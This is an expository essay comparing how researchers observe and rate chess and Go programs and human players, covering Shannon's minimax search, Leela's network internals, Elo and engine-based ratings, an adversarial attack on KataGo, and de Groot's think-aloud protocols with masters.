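# Observing and evaluating game-playing programs and human players

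## What can be observed in a human player and in a program

Chess, Go and similar board games have exact rules, a position fully visible to both players and an undisputed result, so researchers have used them since the 1940s to compare people with engines, the programs that play such games. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly used in much early genetics research. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces how the phrase became part of the field's lore. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) justified the analogy on the practical ground that chess allows programs to be compared with people at every level of human ability.

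Comparing a human player with a program involves two questions, how well each plays and how each arrives at a move. People have long conflated the two. In 1770 the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing automaton, later known as the Mechanical Turk, which toured Europe for 84 years and beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. It was a hoax in which, as Ensmenger recounts, a hidden human player worked the mechanical arm. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that there must be a person inside, since the automaton sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the first article published on that subject, agreed that there was a person inside but rejected Poe's argument. A machine that wins every game is much harder to build than one that wins occasionally, so the losses could not show whether a person or a machine was playing.

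### How a search program chooses a move

Claude Shannon's article also contains the design that most chess programs followed for decades. It starts from the ply, which is one move by one side. Each legal move in a position leads to a new position with its own legal replies, and this branching set of positions is the game tree. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One ply by each side then gives roughly a thousand positions, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120 possible lines. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

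A program therefore has to stop early and estimate. The rule by which it estimates is its evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a number: high if White stands better, low if Black does. Shannon's illustration amounts to giving each side a score and subtracting Black's from White's. The score of one side is:

score = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns that side has. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, three kinds of weak pawn, and M is the number of legal moves. If White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves, the function gives 3 − 1 − 0.5, or +1.5, a modest advantage to White.

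A program can't choose a move from the evaluation alone, because the opponent will reply. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which puts nine positions at the end of the tree. Black will pick the reply with the lowest evaluation, which is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White plays the first move, because its worst outcome is the best of the three. This is the minimax choice. If f(*i*, *j*) is the evaluation after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*, White picks the *i* that maximises the minimum of f(*i*, *j*) over all *j*. A deeper search alternates between minimum and maximum in the same way, working back from the end of the tree to the present position.

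The depth of a program's search can change which move it chooses. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A program that stops after two plies counts the knight as lost and rejects the move, but with one more ply it finds the checkmate. Shannon recognized this problem and gave the example of a queen exchange. Halfway through, White is briefly a queen ahead, so an evaluation at that point is meaningless. He wanted programs to evaluate only quiet positions and to follow forcing lines further than others.

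Every step of this procedure can in principle be inspected, since each position and comparison passes through the machine's memory, though it need not stay there. Shannon calculated that a program looking three moves ahead could manage with about 3,000 bits of memory, because it keeps only a few positions at a time and overwrites the rest. A spectator who sees only the moves may also describe them in terms that correspond to very little inside the program. Shannon observed that assigning high values to positional weaknesses makes the machine a "positional" player, so an apparent temperament can result from a few coefficients.

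### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, with no written list of chess principles. Each layer uses stored weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer, then passes on the results. Training sets the weights. The numbers the network computes while processing a position are its activations, and they vary from one position to another.

Jenner and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine whose code and weights anyone can download. This version has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its input is 12 grids of zeros and ones, one for each kind of piece on each side, plus a few more for information such as castling rights. After every layer, the network holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total. Each layer updates these numbers, partly by moving information between squares.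 The network computes a score for each move from the final numbers for the move's starting and landing squares. It then discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. A network that gives each legal move in a position a probability is called a policy network.

One pass through those layers, without search, is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In the knight puzzle, the network returns a high probability for the knight move. An observer cannot tell from that output whether the network calculated the pawn capture and the rook move or relied on the position's resemblance to others in which a sacrifice had worked.

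Leela uses search in competition. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain that the network's policy output directs the search towards promising moves, a second output predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches, and the engine plays the move the search has visited most often. The policy output is trained on those visit counts, which moves a single pass through the network closer to the answer a long search would have given. Anyone explaining how Leela chooses a move has to specify whether they mean the network or the whole engine.

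The quality of the network's move is an unreliable guide to the calculation behind it. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. Someone who saw only the final move would conclude that the network had not found the solution.

### Access to programs and to people

An experimenter can copy an engine and start it a thousand times from the same position. She can stop the calculation at any layer, read every number, change one of them and let the calculation continue. Shannon's machine, as he first described it, always makes the same move in the same position. He proposed a random choice between nearly equal moves so that an opponent could not win the same game repeatedly. Even then, an experimenter can store the random numbers and repeat the run exactly.

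The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by a researcher who studies artificial networks, describes the advantages of studying such a network rather than a brain. He can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and can return to the same units later and find them unchanged. He also has all the connections and their strengths. Other groups can examine the same network, so they can check each other's findings about a single unit. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it, because probes come out, animals die and cells change. Colleagues working with other animals can't examine that cell at all.

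Brain recordings also cover only part of the brain. The 621,733 neurons in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* came from 139 mice, and in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026) tested their single-neuron probes in six people undergoing surgery. Researchers cannot reset a human player to repeat an experiment exactly, because a master who has studied a position remembers it on the second attempt.

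A large advantage of studying people is that they can answer questions. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to describe their analysis aloud while they looked for the best move. One master examined 16 variations and a total of 44 positions. Shannon's simplest program would have evaluated about a billion positions to look three moves ahead for each side. The master's account is short enough to read, and it uses words that other players already use, such as "pin" and "exposed king". It is harder to establish whether the account is complete or even accurate. An engine's record can be complete and exact but still consist of numbers that correspond to no concept a player has.

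### Three meanings of "opaque"

People who call a program opaque may mean different things. Sometimes they mean that its owner hides how it works. The exhibitors of the Mechanical Turk hid its workings because a person inside was choosing the moves. McCarthy thought that modern computer chess was both a competitive sport and a small commercial business, and that each encouraged "obscurity if not actual secrecy" about improvements.

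In other cases a program's analysis could be examined, but nobody does so. McCarthy had complained since 1979 that commentators annotated games between programs as if people had played them, without knowing which lines the programs had analysed. The programmers could have printed those lines, but they had no reason to under the tournament rules.

People can examine a program's internals and still not understand them. Jenner and colleagues read, replaced and zeroed activations throughout Leela's network, and found good evidence that it takes future moves into account in some positions. But they write that they lack a good understanding of the exact algorithms it has learned.

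*How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, divides the subject a little differently, into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the scale and character of machine learning. Its second category covers people who lack the training to read a program, whereas McCarthy complained about experts who could have read their own programs. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Disclosure helps against secrecy and a printout helps where nobody has looked, but neither does much for a network that its own investigators cannot explain. The human brain fits none of these categories well. Nobody is keeping it secret, but no instrument can record most of its activity during a game.

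Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far complete access can take an investigator, using a chip that engineers already understood, the processor of an early Atari games console. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation that gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, which that game happened to need at that moment and the others did not. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is therefore not specialised for Donkey Kong. Some transistors also switched at rates that followed the brightness of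 the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct part in setting it.

The experiment is a limited guide to game-playing networks because the chip was only starting the games, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. The failure also reflects the particular methods used, since engineering students learn how such a processor works. Even so, it counts against the idea that enough data will produce an explanation by itself. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* more hopefully holds that a patient reader can read algorithms directly from a network's weights. The two positions are closer than they look. Full access makes a hypothesis about a system's inner workings easy to test, as Jonas and Kording accept, but somebody has to think of the right hypothesis first.

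The most widely available evidence is the record of moves and results, which exists for both people and engines. Elo ratings use this record to place players on a single scale of strength. The record is direct evidence of how well a player plays, but only indirect evidence of how the player chooses moves. Players' own reports are the next kind of evidence. Their nearest equivalent in machines is the printed record of a search, and some programs were also designed so that people could follow them. Measurements of eyes and brains provide evidence of processes that people can't report. In the corresponding work on neural networks, researchers read activations, then change them, and find cases in which a network represents a better move than the one it plays. The last kind of evidence is whether players can learn anything by studying what researchers have found inside a program.

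## Judging players by their moves and results

In the 1950s the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for American chess players, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1971. It turns a player's results into a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. A win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The expected score of player A against player B is:

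E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Ra and Rb are the two players' ratings. If A is rated 2400 and B is rated 2200, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A should score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula doesn't distinguish wins from draws, so 76 wins and 24 losses would fit the prediction as well as 52 wins and 48 draws.

After an event, FIDE compares the player's score with the expected score and multiplies the difference by a constant, K, to get the change in rating. If K is 10, A gains 2.4 points for beating B and drops 7.6 for losing. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that FIDE makes K four times as large for young players and beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400. He notes that players with a 200-point lead score slightly under 75% in practice, because the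 ratings are uncertain. Players informally call anyone above 2200 a master. The grandmaster title requires 2500, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014.

### People and programs on one scale

The rating formula does not depend on how a player chooses moves, so a program that plays rated people can earn a rating the same way they do. In the early 1980s, the programs Cray Blitz and Belle became the first to earn ratings above 2200. Deep Thought later earned a rating of 2552 after beating the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

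The shared scale depends on people and programs continuing to play each other, because the predictions use only the differences between ratings. If people play only people and programs play only programs, the differences within each group still predict results within that group, but there are no results from which to estimate the difference between the groups. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change the prediction for any game being played.

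This is close to what happened in chess. Regan estimates that people and computers played a total in the low hundreds of notable games under tournament conditions over 40 years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a program. In 2017 the highest rating on a leading site for engine competitions was 3230. Carlsen's rating of 2882 would give the engine an expected score of 0.88 against him, assuming that the two rating lists share a zero point. The engine is certainly stronger, but how much stronger is much less certain.

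Programmers who had few human opponents tried to extend the rating scale by having programs play weaker versions of themselves. Ken Thompson found that each extra ply of search added about 200 points to Belle's rating, though a later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven plies. Around 1990 this approach led to two contradictory forecasts. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not bring programs to world championship level in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, projected a rating of 3400 for a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Their work led to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Regan judged that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

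### Judging moves by an engine's evaluation

A similar problem arises with players from different eras. Wilhelm Steinitz, champion from 1886, never played Kasparov, and the chain of opponents who connect them is long. In 2006 Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, tried to avoid the problem by ignoring results and judging each move with the chess engine Crafty. They took the world championship matches of fourteen champions, 1,397 games in all, and had Crafty search 12 plies in each position from the twelfth move onward. They then computed:

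mean loss = Σ |evaluation of best move − evaluation of move played| / number of moves

If Crafty evaluates its own choice at +0.50 pawns and the champion's move at +0.30, the champion loses 0.20 pawns on that move. Guid and Bratko left out moves where both evaluations were outside the range from -2 to +2 pawns, because a player who is winning easily often picks a safe move over the best one, and a player who is losing may gamble.

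José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest loss. He also had the easiest positions, so Guid and Bratko devised a measure of difficulty. Crafty's preferred move sometimes changes as it searches deeper. Each time it changed, they added the gap between the best and second-best evaluations at the new depth to the position's total. A position gets a high total when the right move emerges late and is much better than the alternatives. They then estimated each champion's loss if all fourteen had faced the same mix of easy and hard positions.

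| Champion | Mean loss per move | Average difficulty of positions | Estimated loss at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.146 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

With the adjustment, Vladimir Kramnik moves ahead of Capablanca. Most of the other figures barely change.

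Many readers objected that Crafty, with a rating of about 2620, was weaker than several of the players it was used to judge. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Søren Riis (2006) argued that the method measured how closely each champion played like Crafty. Crafty would rank first by definition, and a much stronger engine would score worse the more its moves differed from Crafty's. His example was a bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short in 2001, which Riis considered crushing and perhaps the only winning move. At 12 plies, Crafty rated it more than two pawns worse than its own first choice and didn't place it among its twenty best moves.

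Guid and Bratko replied with a small probability model. Let *p* be the chance that a player finds the best move, *q* the chance that the engine does, and *n* the number of inferior moves, each an equally likely mistake. The engine credits the player when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake, so the player's measured accuracy is:

p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

If an engine finds the best move 70% of the time and there are ten inferior moves, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get measured accuracies of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These figures are far too low, but their order is correct, and the third player gains nothing from being as strong as the engine. In this model, the order stays correct as long as *q*, the engine's probability of finding the best move, is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of inferior moves. With ten inferior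 moves, an engine that found the best move only 10% of the time would still rank the players correctly.

The reply's weakness is that it assumes the player's mistakes and the engine's are independent. Riis argues that they aren't. If Crafty regularly undervalues long-term attacks, it will count good attacking moves as mistakes, which penalizes Kasparov but not Capablanca, who rarely played them. Analyzing more positions won't cancel an error that always runs in the same direction. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, say that small occasional errors average out, which is true but doesn't cover this case.

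To test how much the choice of engine mattered, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with three stronger programs in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Each program ranked Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, at every search depth. In Rybka 3's analysis of all fourteen champions, though, Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, and Bobby Fischer did significantly better than before. The large differences are fairly secure, but the order of champions with similar scores depends on the engine. Riis also raised an objection that a stronger engine cannot resolve. In a position that is a draw with perfect play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good in theory, and the best practical choice depends on what the particular opponent is likely to get wrong.

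### Ratings from moves alone

Regan (2017) recalls in *Chess and Informatics* becoming interested in the subject because of the cheating accusations at the 2006 world championship match. A player accused of getting moves from an engine may simply have faced positions where the right move was obvious. To judge the accusation, an investigator needs to know how often an honest player of that strength would have matched the engine in those positions.

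Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, built a model that supplies this figure. Rybka 3 evaluates up to 50 legal moves in a position, and the model gives each a probability. For move *i*, let *δ* be the loss compared with the best move. If the best move has probability p₀, then:

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₀. The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player. A small *s* means the player is sensitive to small differences in value, and a large *c* means the player more reliably avoids bad moves. Regan and Haworth also shrink *δ* when one side is well ahead, because people then take less care over small differences.

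Suppose a position is level and only two moves are worth considering, one of them 0.65 of a pawn worse than the other. The better move has a probability of about 86% with the values fitted to players rated 2700, and about 75% with the values for players rated 1600. A single move is therefore very weak evidence of a player's strength, and the method needs many moves. Its advantage over judging players by results is that moves are more plentiful. Someone who plays 50 games in a year produces only 50 results but about 1,500 moves worth analysing.

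Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games between players of nearly equal rating, at steps of 100 points. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700 chose Rybka's first move 56.3% of the time, and players rated 1600 chose it 42.9%. Players with the same rating in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s had nearly the same *s*, which counts against the common belief that chess ratings have inflated.

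To rate a particular player, Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fits *s* and *c* to that player's moves, then calculates the average error those values would produce on a fixed set of positions from recent world championships. Everyone therefore takes the same test on paper, though the values still come from the positions each player actually faced. A straight line converts the error into a rating:

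rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

An average error of 0.0572 corresponds to a rating of about 2690. A player who made no errors would be rated 3571, and Regan checks that ceiling using the Elo formula. If a 2800 player can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, that player's expected score is never below 0.01. This corresponds to a gap of about 800 points, so no opponent could earn a rating above about 3600 by playing the 2800 player.

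This method rates Capablanca's play at 2936 in New York in 1927 and Steinitz's at 2352 in his 1886 match. The error ranges are wide. Kasparov's rating for the first nine games of the 1984 championship match, based on 296 moves, is 2487, with a range from 2157 to 2817. His rating for the next twenty games is 3042. He may have improved, but one player's rating over a few games is not very reliable. The model also treats every move as a separate decision, although players often follow a plan for several moves. Regan widens his ranges by 40% to allow for faults like this.

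These ratings need no shared opponents, so they can compare people with programs they hardly ever played. For the 1997 match, Regan gives Deep Blue 2850, with an error of 190 points either way, and Kasparov 2585, with an error of 260. He acknowledges that the method rewards accuracy more than the difficulty a player creates for the opponent, and writes that it "is really measuring similarity" to Rybka 3. Riis made the same objection about a weaker engine. A later project has the same problem in principle. According to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, Jean-Marc Alliot ran the engine Stockfish on a supercomputer to evaluate 26,000 games by world champions, assuming that its moves were almost perfect.

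Regan found independent evidence that engine evaluations are meaningful for human play. He compared Stockfish's evaluations of positions in human games with the points the players went on to score. The scores followed an S-shaped curve of the same form as the Elo formula. The curve was about 60% steeper for players rated around 2600 than for those around 1600, which means the same advantage on the board is worth more to a stronger player.

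### Predicting the move a person will play

The Maia models, neural networks trained on people's chess games, predict the moves a person will make, including mistakes. The first, from 2020, was a set of networks, each for a different range of ratings. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the latest, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. It takes as input the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. They tested it on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, leaving out the first ten moves, which a model can memorise, and moves played after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds.

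Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves. On the same positions, the original Maia predicted 51.6% and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. The previous best model, Allie, reached 55.9% with more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3. It is hard to say how much further accuracy could improve, because the same person may choose a different move in the same position on another day.

Predicting human moves more accurately doesn't show that a model better explains how people choose them. Chess players calculate variations at least some of the time, but Maia-3 runs no search. Adding search to Allie raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A network can learn which moves people tend to choose after calculating without repeating their calculation. The success of the Maia models does show that human errors are regular enough to predict, which an average loss per move cannot reveal.

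### Estimating how far ahead people plan

Researchers can learn about a player's thinking from their moves by writing down a step-by-step procedure for choosing moves, with adjustable numbers for things like search depth, and finding the numbers that best reproduce the player's choices. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

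The model by van Opheusden and colleagues evaluates a position by counting patterns on the board, such as three pieces in a row, and giving each a weight. It expands the most promising line of play first and discards weak branches. To produce errors, it ignores some patterns at random before each move, which imitates lapses of attention, and adds random noise to its evaluations. The researchers adjusted the pattern weights, the rate of lapses, the noise, the size of the search and the threshold for discarding a branch for each player. They defined planning depth as the length of the model's principal variation, the line of play it rates best for both sides.

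The model, fitted to 40 people, predicted 40.8% of moves it had not seen. Then 30 people played over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. Players' pattern weights did not improve. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. Their weights improved too, possibly because they started with worse ones. The commentary *Searching for answers* (2023) places the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

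Other models might fit the same moves with a different depth, so van Opheusden and colleagues looked for evidence outside the moves. The size of the model's search moderately predicted how long people took to move, and the squares it searched resembled those people looked at. In another experiment, they limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. Estimated depth increased with the time allowed, as it should if the estimate reflects calculation. Oddly, the players did not play better with more time. In the model, more frequent lapses accounted for this.

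The trend in planning depth is more convincing than the depth estimates themselves. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has settled. Later moves in its plan are also much vaguer than the first few, so a depth of five in the model needn't mean that a person pictured five definite moves.

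### A Go program that loses to amateurs

All these methods assess players on the positions they usually meet. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for unusual ones. They trained an adversary program by having it repeatedly play the Go engine KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. The adversary learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be stronger than any human professional.

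An early version of the attack won by getting KataGo to pass while the scoring rules for computer Go still counted against it, and Go players objected that this was hardly a defeat. The later attack wins under ordinary rules. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

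The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97% score against KataGo means a lead of about 600 points. That would place it far above KataGo, which is above every professional, and professionals are above the amateurs who beat the adversary. One rating per player cannot represent this circle. Average loss per move does no better, because a strong engine would rate many of the adversary's moves as bad even though they were excellent against KataGo. Riis had described this case.

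The method is simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries. These beat the updated KataGo in 91% of games, a version trained over nine rounds against successive adversaries in 81%, and a version with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in 78%. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the same ring.

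KataGo's rating still predicts its results well against opponents who don't know the trick, but it was never evidence that KataGo understood group safety in the general sense a Go teacher would mean. Human masters may have similar blind spots. These would be harder to find, because nobody can play millions of games against a fixed copy of a professional, and a professional would notice a trick after losing to it a few times.

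### What exactly receives the score

A score may also depend on the software around the player. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments, much like simple video games, whose rules the player has to work out by acting in them. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

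The scores differed because of the harness, the program that passes observations to the model and its actions back to the environment. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the foundation uses this score to compare models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the record of earlier steps available to it when it acts. That result is also valid, but the model and OpenAI's features produced it together, and a reader who saw only that number could easily credit the model with all of it.

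Chess ratings have always depended on the conditions of play as well as the player. A rating for Leela describes the network together with its search, its computer and its time limit. Regan cites an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times faster, so faster chips alone don't explain the progress of chess programs. People's ratings also depend on conditions, since people play with a clock and may not consult notes.

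### The same move from different methods

Results can establish that one player is stronger than another if there are enough games against varied opponents and the conditions are stated. Moves can also show how accurate each player is by a given engine's standard and what sort of mistakes each makes. They are much weaker evidence of how a player chooses moves. Hsu and his colleagues wrote in 1990 that, compared with human thought, their machine "reaches the same ends by different means", and an endgame experiment from 1978 shows how different the means can be.

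Thompson computed a complete table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, which gave Belle the best move in every position. He challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Belle's defence. Under the rules Browne had 50 moves to capture the rook, and perfect play needed at most 31. He failed at his first attempt because Belle moved the rook far from its king, which players had believed to be a mistake. After extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

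When Browne found the best move, he played the same move Belle would have played. He had worked it out from study and calculation, while Belle would have looked it up in its table. The move alone doesn't show this difference, and a hundred more positions from the same endgame wouldn't either if both played them perfectly. A position with an extra pawn might reveal it, because Belle's table has no entry for that position, while Browne could still apply some of what he had learned about keeping a rook from escaping. The ring attack on KataGo worked in the same way, by finding positions where a general understanding of which groups are safe leads to a different move from whatever KataGo had learned. An observer who sees only the moves therefore learns most about a player's method from positions where the possible methods lead to different moves, and has to know what those methods might be before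 choosing the positions.

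## What players say they are thinking

An observer can rarely tell from the moves alone how a player found them, but human players can describe their analysis as they do it. Psychologists call a transcript of such a description a think-aloud protocol. The protocols that Shannon cited came from Adriaan de Groot, who was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player between 1938 and 1943. De Groot (1978) names his participants in *Thought and Choice in Chess*: six grandmasters (including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe), four masters, two Dutch women's champions, five strong Amsterdam players whom he calls experts, and five weaker club players.

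De Groot showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament and to say everything they thought along the way. He had no tape recorder, so they had to name each piece and square clearly enough for him to write down the moves.

He gave 19 players one position, which he called position A. The best of White's 56 legal moves is to capture a knight in the centre with a bishop. If Black recaptures with the other knight, White takes that one too and attacks Black's queen. Black then has to recapture with a pawn, and White wins an undefended bishop. Black has better replies, but White can force a win against those as well. If White makes the first capture with a knight instead, Black escapes by trading pieces.

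Most of the weaker players had trouble because they didn't seriously consider giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, not because of the calculation. Many never mention the capture in their protocols.

### From transcripts to counts

De Groot quantified the protocols by counting fresh starts. A player makes a fresh start each time they begin to analyse a possible first move, even one they have already analysed. One club player made ten in 16 minutes on position A. He looked at knight takes knight three times in a row, then a pawn move, a rook move, knight takes knight again, a bishop move to h6, the same pawn move, and the bishop move twice more. He then played the bishop move.

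The ten fresh starts involved only four different moves. In three of the ten, the player immediately looked again at the same move, so counting repeats in a row as one leaves seven starts. In another three, he returned to a move he had left for something else.

In 46 protocols from various positions, players averaged about nine fresh starts but only four or five different first moves, so about half of the starts returned to a move they had already examined. De Groot called this progressive deepening when the player returned to extend or correct the earlier analysis. One of the women's champions worked on position A for 28 minutes, examined nine different moves and never went back to one after leaving it. De Groot considered this a weakness in how she organised her thinking.

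These counts involve some judgement. Players usually began by orienting themselves, which took about three minutes on average, and de Groot had to decide where that ended and the analysis began. He acknowledges that another reader might choose a different point.

### What grandmasters did differently

De Groot compared five grandmasters with the five experts on position A and found very little difference in how far ahead they calculated. He had expected masters to calculate further than weaker players.

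| Average per player on position A | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Fresh starts | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Different first moves | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Greatest depth in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Even the small differences are unreliable because each group had only five players. Euwe mentioned 76 moves, more than twice as many as any other grandmaster. The other four grandmasters averaged about 25, fewer than the experts did. Alekhine and Paul Keres looked no more than five plies ahead, while one expert reached ten.

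Four of the five grandmasters played the winning capture, but none of the five experts did. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters did better because they saw sooner what mattered in the position and so calculated more relevant lines. Position A is a limited test of depth, though, because the simplest line that justifies the capture is only five plies long. A position with a longer winning line might have separated the groups by depth as well.

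In 1944 de Groot tested his explanation with a different task. He showed players positions from master games, most of them for two to ten seconds, and asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. The four players, each at a different level, were Euwe, de Groot (a weak master), a former champion of Utrecht (the expert) and a club player. Another master chose the positions so that de Groot would not know them. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each scored 93% of the possible points, the expert 68% and the club player 51%. The two weaker players had slightly longer to look at some positions.

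The players' comments suggest how the stronger ones remembered positions. Euwe saw a position of 22 pieces for five seconds and then placed all of them correctly. He said he had seen the crowded pieces around Black's king as one whole, noticed that Black was two pieces ahead, and begun to consider what Black could safely give back. The expert placed 17 pieces correctly but thought the two sides had equal material, missing the most important fact about the position.

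The experiment had only one player at each level, so it can't show how much masters vary. Still, the gap between the top two players and the others was large and appeared within seconds. If much of a grandmaster's advantage comes from what he notices in the first few seconds, verbal protocols will miss most of it, because he notices these things before he says anything useful.

### What players leave out

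De Groot knew that his protocols were incomplete and gave four reasons. Players are unaware of some steps in their thinking. Other steps pass too quickly to put into words, or aren't verbal. Players also suppress thoughts, for example when they notice a mistake before saying it aloud. The grandmaster Savielly Tartakower, who was also a chess journalist, spent the first part of one protocol making polished remarks about the game while avoiding any judgement that might turn out to be wrong.

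Thinking aloud also changes how players think. Most players said it slowed them down. A player talking to himself during a game can manage with "he takes, then I take", but de Groot's players had to spell out each move. De Groot suspected that this made them think in a more deliberate and organised way than usual. Euwe said his protocols gave a fair picture of how he thought in real games, whereas Salo Flohr found it hard to talk and kept falling silent. Comparing their protocols would therefore partly measure how comfortable each man was with thinking aloud.

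The experiment also lacked the pressure of a game. The grandmasters rarely concentrated on a position for more than five or ten minutes, and de Groot inferred from Alekhine's remark about time pressure that Alekhine would have taken much more trouble in a serious game. Some of the weaker players, by contrast, were convinced that de Groot had hidden a winning move in the position and could hardly bring themselves to choose a move.

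De Groot tried other methods to find what the protocols had missed. He stopped some players after ten seconds and asked what they had noticed so far. With the master Nico Cortlever, he used simpler positions that took less time, so that each could describe his thinking afterwards. He had also tried interrupting himself every two minutes during longer analyses, but could not pick up his train of thought again.

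### A protocol drawn as a tree

De Groot's counts show how many moves a player examined, but little about the order in which the player worked through the replies. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the early chess programs, wanted to compare that order with a program's search. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) analyses a single protocol in detail. A player from a college chess club spent almost 17 minutes on position A, speaking about 115 words a minute into a tape recorder.

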